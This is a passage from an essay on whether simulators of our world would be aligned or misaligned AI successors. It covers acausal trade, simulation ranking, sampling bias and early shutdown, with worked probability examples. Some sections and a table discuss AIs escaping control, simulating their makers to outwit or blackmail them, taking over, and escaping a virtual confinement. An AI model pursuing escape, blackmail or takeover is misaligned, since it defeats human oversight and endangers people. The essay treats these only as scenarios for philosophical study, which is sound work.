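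Philosophy Bear also suggests that a generous simulator would want its happy people to differ from one another, because a universe full of identical blissful copies seems worth little more than one of them. After simulating every sufficiently distinct happy upbringing, it might turn to mixed lives like ours and move people somewhere better when they died. But it is hard to see how a simulator would run out of distinct happy lives. Philosophy Bear cites a claim by Chalmers that a kilogram of matter could simulate a century of life for ten billion people. At that rate, a galaxy of 3 × 10⁴² kilograms could simulate 3 × 10⁵² lives, and 175 independent yes-or-no differences would be enough to make them all distinct. The simulator would have this reason to create mixed lives only if two happy lives must differ a great deal before both are worth creating, and Philosophy Bear admits that nobody knows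 how to measure this.

A benevolent AI might also try to run more simulations than cruel or indifferent simulators do. If it ran many copies of a suffering person's life in which the pain soon stopped, that person could expect to be in one of those copies. Turchin and colleagues call the general strategy "measure manipulation" and doubt that it is feasible or desirable. If aligned successors had the resources to pursue it and together ran nine copies for every one run by misaligned AIs, 90% of simulated observers would have aligned simulators, however rare alignment was.

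An indifferent AI uses only the computing its question requires, while a civilization that cares about simulated people may feel it owes them more. A commenter under *Our Reality* imagines simulators who give everyone who dies an afterlife of a billion years. Adding this to a 30-year simulation would multiply the computing for each person by about 33 million. However, a civilization that values happy lives might have spent those resources on happy people anyway. The afterlife would then take nothing from the budget for simulations, and C would be about the same for both kinds of simulator.

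So the share could differ the most, perhaps by a factor of millions, and there are plausible reasons for it to be larger on either side.

### Motives that both kinds share

Some motives for running simulations don't depend on whether the simulator is a civilization that kept control of its AI or an AI that escaped control. One is cooperation with distant civilizations. It seems odd that we find ourselves at a turning point in history, and simulators' interest in turning points would explain this only if simulated turning points contained a large proportion of all the minds that will ever exist. Curiosity about one's ancestors would hardly justify simulating so many minds, but cooperation might.

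This form of cooperation is called evidential cooperation in large worlds, and it is one kind of acausal trade. Suppose someone reasons much as you do but is too far away for any signal to reach. If you decide to promote their goals as well as your own, that is evidence that they have decided to promote yours. But you need to know their goals. If a civilization's values take their lasting form during its AI transition, you could learn those goals by simulating the transitions of many other civilizations, and doing so might be worth a large share of anyone's resources.

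Skeptics reply that a species' values may depend mostly on its biology. If so, simulators would focus on evolution and perhaps skip the transition, so few of the people they simulated would live during it. However, evolution may have regularities that allow shortcuts, while simulators may have to run a technological society's full history to learn how its values settle. Another objection is that turning points are miserable to live through, so partners who cared about this would agree on a method that simulated as few of them as possible.

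An AI that wants paperclips and a benevolent civilization could both use this kind of cooperation to get more of what they value in distant places. Miles's objection about studying rivals therefore applies here too. The motive by itself is no evidence about alignment.

The online dialogue *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* extends the argument to simulations made for other reasons. Any simulation of our period would contain information about who holds power after advanced AI, what they value and whether they want to trade. Somebody who ran one for entertainment could sell that information to traders, who would then run fewer simulations themselves. If traders wanted 1,000 histories and 600 had already been simulated for entertainment, the total might be 1,000 instead of 1,600. Adding up the simulations each purpose would need on its own would therefore overstate the rate.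 Such sales also require several parties with their own computers, which seems more likely in a civilization than under a single AI.

The replies raise several problems. People who produce useful information by accident often don't sell it. Players might also run an event ten times and keep the most entertaining version, which would make their histories a poor guide to real civilizations. A more fundamental problem is that nobody has a decision theory reliable enough to show that acausal trade happens. Even if it does, there are too many civilizations to simulate them all, so traders could only study a sample and base their dealings with the rest on the average. A civilization might then benefit without running any simulations itself. The dialogue's author answers that if each civilization simulated a million others, each would on average be simulated a million times, and that everyone could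 reward only those they saw being generous. It is unclear whether civilizations would reach that arrangement.

Fear of someone stronger is another motive that both kinds of simulator share. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a bargain that only a civilization in control of its AI could offer, but an unaligned AI could also run the test proposed in *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*. In that test, the simulators reward whoever treats weaker beings kindly, hoping that their own powerful adversaries will suspect they are in a similar test and be merciful. The post argues that running such tests would benefit agents with most goals, including one that wants the highest average density of paperclips across the multiverse.

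A self-improving AI, whether aligned or misaligned, has its own alignment problem, because it has to make sure that improved versions of itself keep its goals. Turchin and colleagues suggest that such an AI might simulate the birth of AIs to find out whether a new design is safe.

Even so, a shared motive doesn't guarantee equal rates, since moral bans could still hold s_A well below s_M.

### Attempts at a ranking

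Turchin and colleagues try to rank simulations by listing the purposes an advanced civilization might have for running them and guessing how many runs each would need. We added the last column of the table, which follows from our definitions.

| Purpose | Their guess at the number of runs | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Confining a new AI in a virtual world | Tens to thousands | Anyone who builds AI |
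| Simulating its makers to outwit or blackmail them | Tens to thousands | An AI trying to escape control |
| Producing training data for a new AI | Probably not many | Either kind of successor |
| Resurrecting the dead | One, if done correctly | Mostly aligned successors |
| Making every hostile AI doubt that its world is real | Perhaps trillions | Mostly aligned successors |
| Finding out which AIs other civilizations create | Many, with no figure | Either kind of successor |

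They also apply what they call Occam's razor for simulations. Many possible worlds could produce any given experience, and they expect the ones that need the least computing to be the most numerous. Most people have seen a nuclear explosion only on film, for example, because films of explosions are much cheaper than explosions. They estimate that simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ for one human mind. They conclude that we are most likely in a simulation that needs little computing and centres on one or a few observers.

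That last step is doubtful, because a simulation that takes little computing in total may still take a lot per observer. Suppose a convincing world takes as much computing as ten brains, however many people live in it. A simulation with one conscious person then uses 11 brains' worth of computing per observer, while one with 1,000 uses 1.01. With a fixed amount of computing, the larger simulations would produce almost 11 times as many observers. Solitary simulations would dominate only if simulators often had purposes that needed just one conscious person.

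Turchin and colleagues favour two explanations of our position in history. Either an alien civilization is investigating why it sees no others, or an AI descended from human civilization is simulating variants of its own origin. This ranks simulators by species and purpose, but not by whether their AI is aligned. The aliens may have kept control of their AI or lost it, and the AI exploring its origins may or may not share its makers' values. Turchin and colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to be in charge in either case, but think we may not be able to guess exactly what type.

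A commenter in an online discussion about whether anyone would bother to simulate us offers some numbers about "measure", a weight that lets us compare groups even when both are infinite. An infinite universe could contain infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, so we couldn't compare them by counting. Similarly, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, but even numbers make up about half of any long stretch of whole numbers.

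The commenter guesses that simulations for science and trade have more than 1/100,000 of all measure, and that perhaps half of this belongs to people in roughly our position. Ancestor simulations of the transition might have less than a trillionth of all measure. Successors might get most of their information for trade from abstract reasoning, but the commenter thinks this has diminishing returns, so they would still run many simulations.

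Unsimulated transition-era observers might have far less than one part in 100,000 of the total weight. If 10³⁰ equally weighted people ever exist, and 10¹⁰ of them live through unsimulated transitions, those 10¹⁰ have one part in 10²⁰ of the weight. Half of 1/100,000 is 500 trillion times as much.

The two guesses imply that simulations for science and trade outweigh ancestor simulations by at least ten million to one. The commenter warns that doubts about this whole way of thinking should bring the probabilities much closer together. For example, a 90% chance that the ratio is ten million to one and a 10% chance that the two are equally common would average to about 5% for ancestor simulations, or odds of only 19 to 1 against them. The estimate compares the purposes of simulations, and aligned and misaligned successors could both want simulations for science and trade, so it doesn't favour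 either kind of successor.

A commenter in another discussion does connect the ranking to alignment, arguing that ancestor simulations require very good outcomes, which seem rare. But civilizations with aligned AI could be rare and still run most of the simulations, and an AI that took over could also simulate its own past.

Measure could also change how much a simulation's resource use matters. Turchin and colleagues consider, as a preliminary idea, whether a mind's measure might be proportional to the energy its computation uses. If a computer were sliced lengthwise into two thinner computers running the same mind, it seems wrong that the weight of that mind's experience should double, and tying weight to energy prevents this. Simulated people would still outweigh real ones if simulations were numerous enough. With simulated minds a million times as energy-efficient as a human brain and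 a billion simulations for every real world, they would do so by 1,000 to one.

On this view, C doesn't affect the comparison between simulators. An AI that found a way to run a brain on a millionth of the energy could run a million times as many, but each would have a millionth of the weight. The total weight would depend only on the resources that went into conscious simulations. A misaligned AI would therefore not increase the total weight of its simulations by making them more efficient, and a benevolent AI could give its simulations more weight by using more energy than they needed.

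### Does our world look like the work of one kind?

Another approach is to ask which simulators would produce a world like ours. Miller and Turchin point to pandemics and genocides that nobody prevented, historical storylines that break off unresolved, and the dullness of most lives. They observe that people who play games set in the past usually prefer to be kings rather than peasants. They also think that simulators running a game would care much less whether the inhabitants guessed they were simulated than simulators studying us would, because the latter would need us to behave as unsimulated people do.

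Most of this is evidence against our world being a simulation run for entertainment. It bears on alignment only because a civilization that kept control of its AI seems more likely to run such simulations than an AI with a single goal would be. Suppose you believe you are simulated and divide your credence among three kinds of simulator. The table uses invented probabilities that each kind would produce a world with as much apparent suffering, as many dull lives and as little plot as ours.

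| Simulator and purpose | Credence before | Chance of a world like ours | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, entertainment | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Aligned, research | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Misaligned, research | 50% | 90% | 87% |

We get the last column by multiplying the two numbers in each row, which gives 0.006, 0.06 and 0.45, and dividing each product by their total, 0.516. The features of our world raise the probability of a misaligned simulator from 50% to 87%. But this result depends heavily on the 30% in the second row. If aligned researchers valued accuracy as much as misaligned simulators do, that figure would also be 90%, and the probability of a misaligned simulator would rise only to 71%. All of that increase would come from ruling out entertainment.

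We can use the same figures to estimate how transitions usually end. We set both simulation rates to 1,000, so that simply being simulated favours neither H1 (transitions usually go well) nor H2 (they usually end in loss of control). As in the table, we assume aligned simulators split their runs three to two between entertainment and research. Of every 1,000 people that aligned simulators create, 132 live in a world like ours (2% of the 600 in entertainment runs plus 30% of the 400 in research runs), compared with 900 for misaligned simulators. Counting only those people, S is 196 under H1 and 733 under H2. SIA then gives H2 a probability of 79%, or 66% if aligned researchers value accuracy as much as misaligned ones.

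Under SSA, the probability of H2 depends on the reference class. If the class includes every transition-era observer, the probability is also 79%, because only 22% of simulated people under H1 live in a world like ours, compared with 81% under H2. If the class includes only people whose world looks like ours, and all base transitions look like ours, the probability stays at about 50%, because nearly everyone in the class is simulated under both hypotheses.

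These calculations treat the suffering we see as real, but a caring simulator might fake much of it. The post on karma tests suggests skipping the computations that involve suffering, using actors, and editing people's beliefs to cover inconsistencies. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI could switch off a person's experience whenever pain passed some threshold and leave false memories of the pain. A commenter under *Our Reality* argues that an aligned AI interested only in how people decide about AI could fake most of the suffering, because the people making those decisions mostly live fairly happy lives. If aligned researchers did this, their worlds would look like ours but contain less suffering, and the 30% in the table would rise.

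Your own pain is harder to explain away. A participant in the same discussion who has chronic pain said they were as sure of it as of being conscious. Another replied that nobody else could rely on this report, since in such a simulation the person making it might not be conscious. On this reasoning, you can rely only on your own experience, and even your memories of past pain might be false. Your evidence against a simulator who switches off intense pain is therefore strong if you are in agony and very weak if you are mostly content.

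An aligned simulator might also allow real suffering. Philosophy Bear imagines confronting such a simulator, who replies that her computing budget is for research, that a blissful world would spoil the results, and that the alternative for its inhabitants was never to exist. She has made sure that every life is worth living, by simulating the most miserable lives only sparsely or by adding an afterlife. Philosophy Bear thinks this defence is at least coherent on some ethical views. Others in the discussion of *Our Reality* add that the suffering might be justified if the simulation helped avert a greater disaster, or that an aligned AI might hold a moral theory on which existence is good despite moments of suffering.

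We also risk counting objections to suffering twice. Civilizations that refuse to simulate painful histories lower s_A, and those that simulate only pleasant histories lower the chance that an aligned simulator's world looks like ours. If we have already reduced s_A for moral bans, the chances in the table should describe only the civilizations that still run simulations. Those civilizations probably mind suffering less or value accuracy more, so their simulated worlds would look more like ours than those of aligned civilizations in general.

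Some other features on Miller and Turchin's list are weak evidence about the kind of simulator. They say that our world's complexity fits a simulator who needs an accurate model and that its simple physical laws fit one who wants to save computing, though they admit that these two points conflict. A feature is evidence for one kind of simulator only if other kinds would have been less likely to produce it. An aligned researcher with a limited budget would also want an accurate world that took little computing to run.

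## Would our own transition be a fair sample of real ones?

Our world is our most detailed evidence of how a civilization behaves as it approaches an AI transition. We can see whether companies race each other, whether governments cooperate and how careful people are. If we live in a simulation, these observations are evidence about base reality only to the extent that the simulators copied it, and the simulators may have had reasons to depart from it.

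### Replays and samples

A simulator could replay its own past or explore histories that never happened. In a faithful replay, our transition copies one that happened outside the simulation, and we could infer how the original ended from who is running the replay. If the simulators still hold the values of the people we are copies of, the original ended aligned. If the simulator is an AI that escaped those people's control, it ended misaligned. If the original left no successor, an outsider must have reconstructed it. Turchin and colleagues imagine aliens who reach Earth long after humans have died out, find our DNA and recreate us, perhaps in a simulation.

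Even a perfect replay would reveal how only one transition ended, and that transition wouldn't be chosen at random. Suppose 100 cautious and 100 reckless species go through a transition in base reality. Ninety of the cautious species keep control of their AI and ten lose it, while ten of the reckless species keep control and ninety lose it. If each aligned civilization replays its past ten times and each escaped AI does so 1,000 times, there are 10,900 replays of cautious histories and 90,100 of reckless ones. About 89% of the replays then show a reckless species, although only half of all species are reckless. This bias arises without anyone intending it, because reckless species more often lose control of their AI and escaped AIs run more replays in this example.

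It is also hard to make a replay match the original. Turchin and colleagues point out that quantum uncertainty and complexity would prevent even the most advanced simulation from reproducing the real world exactly. If a transition depended on 20 decisions, and each had a 95% chance of going the same way again, only 36% of unguided runs would match the original on all of them. A simulator who wanted a replay would have to steer the runs or discard those that drifted, and people in the discarded runs would have lived through a history that differed from the real one.

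Many simulators might prefer histories that differ from their own. Greene argues that simulations with adjustable starting conditions would be enormously valuable to researchers, who could use them to better study what would have happened if the past had been different. If we live in such a simulation, our transition isn't a copy of a real one. The simulators' own history also wouldn't determine how ours will end, since a civilization that aligned its AI and wanted to know how close it came to disaster would create many worlds in which people lose control of AI.

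The simulators' world might not have contained humans. Turchin and colleagues suggest that Earth may never have existed outside the simulation, and that a non-human intelligence might be trying out different starting conditions for evolution. They compare this to our computer games about magical dragons. In that case, no base civilization would share our history, so we could learn about base transitions only by treating ours as one draw from a collection of simulated transitions. Whether that works depends on how the simulators chose the collection.

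### Why reckless species might be overrepresented

*Our Reality* suggests that a misaligned AI sampling histories to learn about its rivals would sample some kinds of history more than others. Miller and Turchin think this explains the "peculiar stupidity" with which humans race to build an AI they can't control. They reason that far more possible AIs fail to serve their makers than serve them. A simulator would therefore need many more runs of a species like ours than of a wise one to learn what its AI would be like.

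Survey statisticians use a similar rule. To estimate an overall average as accurately as possible from a fixed number of interviews, they sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. Suppose the quantity a simulator wants to estimate has a standard deviation nine times as large among AIs built by reckless species as among AIs built by cautious ones. A simulator following this rule would give reckless species a selection weight of nine relative to cautious ones, so the ratio of reckless to cautious species would be nine times as high in its simulations as in base reality.

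We can see how this affects our evidence by comparing two hypotheses about base reality. Under R, 90% of species are reckless when they build AI, and under C only 50% are. These figures are illustrative, and we hold the number of simulations fixed so that both hypotheses produce equally many simulated people. Each reckless species counts nine times as much as a cautious one. Out of every 100 species under R, the 90 reckless ones therefore count for 810 and the ten cautious ones for ten, so 98.8% of simulations show a reckless species. Under C, the 50 reckless species count for 450 and the 50 cautious ones for 50, so the share is 90%.

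If you find yourself in a reckless simulated world, that observation favours R over C by 98.8 to 90, or only 1.1 to 1. Without the selection, it would favour R by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1. Starting from even odds, your credence in R would rise to 52% with the selection and to 64% without it. The same calculation with other selection weights gives these results:

| How often simulators run a reckless species, compared with a cautious one | Reckless share of simulations under R | Reckless share of simulations under C | Odds for R after seeing recklessness |
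|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth as often | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| Equally often | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Three times as often | 96.4% | 75% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Nine times as often | 98.8% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 times as often | 99.9% | 99.0% | 1.01 to 1 |

Selection in favour of reckless species makes a cautious world stronger evidence for C. With a selection weight of nine, 1.2% of simulations are cautious under R, compared with 10% under C, so people in a cautious simulated world should favour C by about eight to one. Without the selection, the odds would be five to one.

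The fixed number of simulations matters for SIA. Suppose instead that simulators run nine simulations for each reckless species and one for each cautious species. With 100 species, there are then 810 reckless simulations under R and 450 under C. Under SIA, these totals favour R by 1.8 to 1, just as if there had been no selection. Under SSA, with simulated transition-era observers as the reference class, what matters is the share of simulations that are reckless, and the ratio is still 1.1 to 1. A fixed number seems more realistic for a simulator doing a survey, because the number of runs it needs depends on the accuracy it wants, much as a pollster doesn't need ten times the sample in a country with ten times the population.

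Miller and Turchin's claim about selection also weakens their argument, which assumes that humans are a fairly typical species. If the simulators run saner species less often, we could be typical of simulated species but far from typical of real ones. And if we would have seen our own recklessness almost regardless of how common misaligned AIs are, it can't be strong evidence that they are common.

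The selection might also go the other way and favor wise species. Aligned AIs want what their makers want, so they could be as varied as the species that build them. The simulator would then need to simulate many wise species, even if it simulated each only once. A simulator that wanted equally accurate forecasts for reckless and wise species, however common each was, might simulate both kinds equally often. Half of all simulations would then be reckless under both R and C, so seeing recklessness would not be evidence for either.

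### Extra runs for close calls

Simulators might also favor histories whose outcomes are uncertain. A commenter under *Our Reality* explains the idea with a poker-playing program. To find out how well it plays, you could simulate 100 million hands. Or you could deal 100,000 starting positions, play each 100 times, and then play the 10,000 least predictable ones 1,000 times each, for a total of 20 million hands. You can repeat this process at each later stage of the game. You lose little by neglecting positions in which the program always folds, because you already know how they turn out.

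A simulator that did the same with civilizations would run more versions of histories in which small accidents could change the result. The commenter therefore expects people in such simulations to see important events depend on coincidences that could easily have gone the other way, and agreed with another commenter that a civilization that steered reliably towards one outcome would have fewer copies. A finely balanced transition in our world would therefore be weak evidence that transitions in base reality are finely balanced.

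The simulators can correct for this uneven sampling. If they run one kind of history 50 times as often as it occurs, they can count each of those runs as a fiftieth of a run. People inside the simulation can't make this correction because they don't know how much each kind of history was oversampled.

Other features of our world could also come from selection. Miller and Turchin think we would be worth simulating only if no aliens were around to constrain us, so a simulated sky might look empty even if the real one was crowded. They also suspect that the simulator has sped up recent progress in computing, AI and biotechnology to reach the important part sooner. The pace of our transition would then be a poor guide to the pace of real ones. But the speedup might defeat the simulator's purpose, since a civilization with less time to prepare could build a different AI.

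Simulators interested in disasters might choose dangerous starting conditions. Turchin and colleagues describe simulations that test whether a certain type of civilization destroys itself, for example through a nuclear arms race between two powers. Catastrophe would be very likely in these simulations because of the conditions chosen. Its frequency there wouldn't show how often real civilizations destroy themselves, just as crash tests don't show how often cars crash on the road.

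### Why a simulation might stop early

Even a perfectly representative simulation might not run long enough to show its inhabitants how their transition ends. The simulators might stop it because it has become too expensive or dangerous, or because they have learned what they wanted to know.

Simulating eight billion brains at 10¹⁴ operations per second each takes about 8 × 10²³ operations per second. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the Bitcoin network alone was performing about 10²³ operations per second in 2019, and they argue that a simulator couldn't easily approximate its work. If simulated people built one planet-sized computer like Bostrom's, which performs 10⁴² operations per second, and the simulator had to reproduce all its work, the simulation would need about 10¹⁸ times as much computing. A newly created superintelligence might also run simulations of its own.

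Turchin and colleagues consider this kind of overload the most probable cause of termination. They also note that if the simulators stop before an AI begins to improve itself, they miss the most interesting data, but if they stop afterwards, the simulation may already need enormously more computing.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives another reason to expect limits. Simulators who fear that nested simulations will get their own world shut down have a reason to end any simulation whose inhabitants try to create simulations. The paper concludes that, if we are simulated, our simulation probably has constraints of this kind.

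Saad notes that nobody knows whether a virtual environment could safely confine a superintelligent system, which might escape in a way its keepers hadn't imagined. Simulators with the same worry might shut down a simulation when a superintelligence appeared or seemed likely to appear. On this view, progress towards superintelligence increases the risk of shutdown even if the AI would have been friendly.

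Simulators may also end a simulation because it has served its purpose. Saad's examples include research simulations that are no longer informative and games that end when somebody wins. If the simulators wanted to learn what kind of AI a species would build, they might have their answer as soon as the design was settled.

Some simulators would have reasons to keep the simulation running. Matolcsi's bargain, for example, can't work unless the simulated AI takes over and has time to show how it behaves. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent simulated AI might merge with the AI that created the simulation, while an evil one would face shutdown or punishment.

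If simulators treat good and bad endings differently, the people who see how their transition ended are not a fair sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 simulated transitions end in loss of control, and the simulators stop those runs immediately but let the other 100 continue. Everyone who sees how their transition ended will have seen it end well, even though 90% ended badly.

### Should people in a simulation expect a short future?

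The commenter who separated three questions about the Great Filter also argued that if we live in a simulation, we should expect a large late filter inside it. A detailed simulation of a civilization that spreads to the stars takes vastly more computing than one of an early civilization, so there are probably far more simulations of early civilizations. Almost everyone in our position would then live in a simulation whose inhabitants never reach the simulated stars, plausibly because somebody turns it off first.

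Simulating a full galactic history could take far more computing than simulating only a transition. Suppose a galactic civilization has 10²⁰ people for a million years, and each brain again takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Simulating all of them would take about 3 × 10⁴⁷ operations, enough for roughly 400 trillion 30-year simulations of eight billion people. Even if simulators spent a million times as much computing on full galactic histories as on short simulations, there would be about 400 million short simulations for every full history. Each full history includes only one transition, so someone living through a transition would have about a one in 400 million chance of being in a simulation that continues to a galactic civilization.

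The commenter would call this a late filter too, and therefore describes the simulation hypothesis as one way the SIA doomsday argument could come true, rather than a refutation of it. The difference is partly one of terminology, but the cause of the short future matters for questions about AI. In base reality, a late filter means something destroys civilizations or keeps them from spreading through space. In a simulation, the future could be short because the simulators have limited resources, whatever happened to civilizations like ours outside the simulation.

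Saad makes a similar distinction for the older doomsday argument, which is about the total number of people who will ever live. He thinks the simulation argument fits well with a version that predicts doom for beings like us in our simulation, but not for the wider class of beings we belong to. For example, a simulation could end tomorrow while its simulators flourished for billions of years.

Turchin and colleagues roughly estimate how much time our simulation has left. They assume that the present is a random moment in it, so we are probably somewhere near the middle. They suggest that simulators studying the fate of civilizations would cover about 150 years, from the beginning of the 20th century to the arrival of self-improving AI, because most of the critical choices fall in that period. A simulation that started in 1900 would then end around 2050. But this date depends on a guess about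 which years would interest simulators, and we can't see when our simulation began. If it began 5,000 years ago, with recorded history, the same reasoning would allow thousands more years.

A simulation ending early would not be evidence that base transitions end badly. If simulators stop every run when a superintelligence appears, each run will stop there whether most base transitions go well or most end in loss of control, so the stop doesn't change the odds between those two hypotheses. The inhabitants couldn't use the evidence anyway, because they would have seen only the approach to a transition. The simulators would also have chosen which approaches to simulate.

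### A prediction about when the simulation ends

Miller and Turchin make some predictions that they call falsifiable. They expect the simulation to end or reset after humans lose control to a superintelligence or ensure that they never create one. They say it might also end if humans guaranteed that they could create only one particular type of superintelligence. In each case, the simulator would have learned what it wanted to know about us. A commenter who found their post persuasive noticed that this implies we might be shut down even if we succeed at alignment.

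The prediction about loss of control is hard to reconcile with Miller and Turchin's own warning that running a simulated superintelligence could be dangerous. By the time anybody lost control, an AI capable of taking over would already be running, so a cautious simulator would stop before then. But stopping that early makes sense only if the AI's lasting goals are already clear from its makers' choices.

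The prediction is also much easier to refute than to confirm. If the simulation ended, nobody inside would be there to observe it, and if it reset, nobody would remember. If we were in base reality and a takeover killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe that either. We could get evidence only if life continued, for example if an AI took over and left people alive, or if humanity gave up AI permanently and nothing happened.

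Suppose you give Miller and Turchin's hypothesis a 50% chance, humanity renounces superintelligence, and the world is still here 100 years later. If there was only a 10% chance that the simulator would have waited that long, your credence should fall to about 9%. But *Our Reality* doesn't specify how long the simulator would wait. In the comments, one defender of the idea suggests that a long but temporary pause in AI development could keep the simulation running, since the simulator would have to wait for the result. A defender could explain the world's survival by arguing that the simulator doubted the ban would last. The more likely the simulator was to wait, the less the world's survival counts against the hypothesis.

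In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin assume the simulation will be shut down and ask the simulator to extend it, saying the extra computing would be negligible. This is doubtful if most of the computing goes into brains, because continuing a 30-year simulation for another 30 years would double its total computing and use resources that could have run a second sample. The extra computing might be negligible compared with the AI's total resources, but then the original simulation would be too.

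Even if the simulation stopped when Miller and Turchin predict, this would not show that its simulator was misaligned. A civilization that kept control of its AI and wanted to know how often others fail would have its answer at the same moment. It would also have the same reasons as a misaligned simulator to avoid simulating a superintelligence. It might treat the inhabitants more kindly afterwards, but they would see no sign of that before the end.

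## Can anyone inside a simulation learn about the world outside it?

Everything we know about computers, physics and AI companies comes from the world around us. If that world is a simulation, its makers chose what we see, and their own world may be nothing like ours. Even the estimates of computing power that make simulations seem possible could be part of the fiction. Critics have raised this objection to the simulation argument itself, and it also applies to any conclusion about how AI transitions end in base reality.

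### When the conclusion undermines the evidence

In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) objects that Bostrom trusts some of our evidence and doubts the rest without a good reason. Bostrom's claim that a mature civilization could run huge numbers of simulations assumes that our science is right about the physical limits of computing. He also assumes that we have no evidence about whether we are simulated, since otherwise we should go by that evidence instead of the fraction of people who are. That would mean we can't even tell whether we have real human hands. But we surely know at least as much about our hands as about the limits of computing, so Bostrom has to give up one of these assumptions.

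Bostrom could stop relying on our evidence about computing and argue that the conclusion is much the same whether or not we are simulated. If we aren't simulated, the evidence is sound and the trilemma follows. If we are, the trilemma's strangest possibility, that we almost certainly live in a simulation, is already close to the truth. Birch replies that this doesn't tell us how confident to be that we are simulated. In his version of Bostrom's junk DNA example, somebody tells you that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the 60%. If you do have such a reason, you have other evidence about whether you carry the stretch, so you shouldn't rely on the percentage alone.

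A reader of the paper gave a reason to treat the apparent fraction of simulated people as a minimum after all. Let x be that fraction and p the chance that it is accurate. Suppose that if it is inaccurate, that is because you are simulated. Your credence that you are simulated is then xp + (1 − p), which can't be less than x. If x is 60% and p is one half, your credence is 80%. Birch called this a good objection but thought a more careful formulation would avoid it. The calculation leaves out two possibilities: that you are unsimulated and wrong about computing, and that you are deceived in some other way.

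If our world is a simulation, the computer running it must be able to do everything our computers do. But this doesn't show that it could match a planet-sized computer, because nobody here has built one, and a simulator could end the program before anyone switched one on. The computer running our world might also use different materials and obey different laws, so our engineering estimates needn't apply to it.

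The philosopher Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, finds a similar flaw in an argument about Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form by chance from randomly moving matter. Suppose physics implies that most minds with exactly your experiences are Boltzmann brains. Their numbers then suggest that you are one too. But physics also implies that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star, which would be false if we were Boltzmann brains. Schwarz concludes that we shouldn't spread our credence evenly over everyone who shares our experiences, and that scenarios in which our methods of investigation fail deserve very little credence to begin with.

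Schwarz concedes that simulations are a harder case. David Chalmers argues that tables and trees in a simulation would be real tables and trees, whatever they were made of. If Chalmers is right, our methods would be reliable about what exists around us and unreliable only about whether anything else exists. Schwarz grants that believing we are in a simulation on evidence from those methods may not be incoherent, though he still finds it implausible. If Schwarz is right, we probably aren't simulated, and it is less pressing to ask what would follow if we were, but he hasn't shown that the question has no answer.

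### Two types of simulation argument

One philosopher who accepts much of this criticism thinks it defeats only one of two types of simulation argument.

A Type 1 argument starts from our ordinary picture of the world. You locate yourself in history, then add the simulations your descendants will run. Most people in this larger picture with experiences like yours are simulated, so you can't tell where in it you are.

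Usually, though, you can tell which person on your map you are. Suppose the government passes a law that all simulations must be of squid-people with tentacles, and everyone expects the law to hold. Your map then contains huge numbers of simulated squid-people, but you have hands, so you aren't one of them. The same is true of simulations of human history. If no record of your bookshelf survives, nobody in the simulations on your map sees exactly the books you see, so you aren't one of those people either. A Type 1 argument works only if the map includes other people with exactly your experiences.

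Looking at a bookshelf still seems a bad way to find out whether you are simulated, and a Type 2 argument explains why. Suppose that, before you know anything about yourself, you consider a universe with one unsimulated 21st century and nine simulated ones, and a certain shelf of books stands in one of the ten. You have no reason to expect it in one century more than another, so you give each of the ten possibilities the same probability. When you later look up and see the shelf, all ten still fit, and the chance that your century is the unsimulated one is 10%. Your mistake earlier was to draw only one map instead of ten, one for each century the shelf could be in.

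Type 2 arguments survive Birch's objection better because they explain why we should doubt our place in the world while keeping the rest of our picture of it. They are safest when the worlds we compare have the same number of observers, since SIA and SSA then agree. When the numbers differ, a world can come out as more probable just because it has more observers. Suppose science has shown that simulations are prohibitively expensive, everyone finds them immoral, and an asteroid is about to kill us all. Suppose also that there might be a much bigger universe in which somebody simulates our situation an astronomical number of times. You would have to conclude that you were in the bigger universe, unless you had initially considered it less probable by a similarly large factor. The philosopher who distinguishes the two types is wary of his own preferred version for this reason.

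His caution limits what we can infer about AI. With simulation rates of 10 for aligned outcomes and 1,000 for misaligned ones, there are 108 simulated people for each unsimulated one under H1 (transitions usually go well) and 801 under H2 (they usually end in loss of control). People under either hypothesis can use a Type 2 argument limited to equal numbers to conclude that they are probably simulated, but not to work out which hypothesis is more likely. The shift towards H2 requires SIA or something like it.

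### Trusting the evidence only if we are unsimulated

Thomas designed his argument partly to avoid Birch's objection. The classic argument relies on evidence that most people actually are simulated, which would be hard to get from inside a simulation. Thomas's theorem uses only the ratio we should expect if we are *not* simulated, and in that case our evidence about computers is sound.

The philosopher with the two types objects that Thomas applies the lesson of the simulation argument only once. Suppose you start out 99% confident that humans will never run simulations and give 1% to a future with a million simulations of our period. In a world with that future, you are a million times as likely to be simulated as not. Thomas's argument keeps the 99 to 1 ratio between being unsimulated in a world without simulations and being unsimulated in a world with them, which makes the odds that you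 are simulated 1,000,000 to 100, or 99.99%. But you could also leave the 99% alone and divide the other 1% between being simulated and unsimulated in the world with simulations. Your credence that you are simulated would then be only about 1%. The first treatment corresponds to SIA and the second to SSA, and Thomas's theorem leaves the disagreement between them open.

We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Most simulated universes probably aren't, because it takes less computing to simulate an inhabited corner and make the rest look real. If we compare ourselves only with people whose universes really are vast and mostly lifeless, few of them are simulated. If we compare ourselves with everyone whose universe looks that way, we seem to be ignoring something we know. Thomas suggests that our evidence may be only that the universe looks vast and mostly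 lifeless, or that a high expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people may prevent us from knowing more. He thinks the second view is defensible but admits he has no compelling argument for it.

Even if Thomas's argument succeeds, we learn little from it about the simulators. He interprets our evidence by assuming that we are not simulated, then concludes that this assumption is probably false. He says that people in a simulation couldn't have much evidence about how many people there are in base reality. They also couldn't have much evidence about how many AI transitions in base reality end well.

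### What if the simulators copied their own world?

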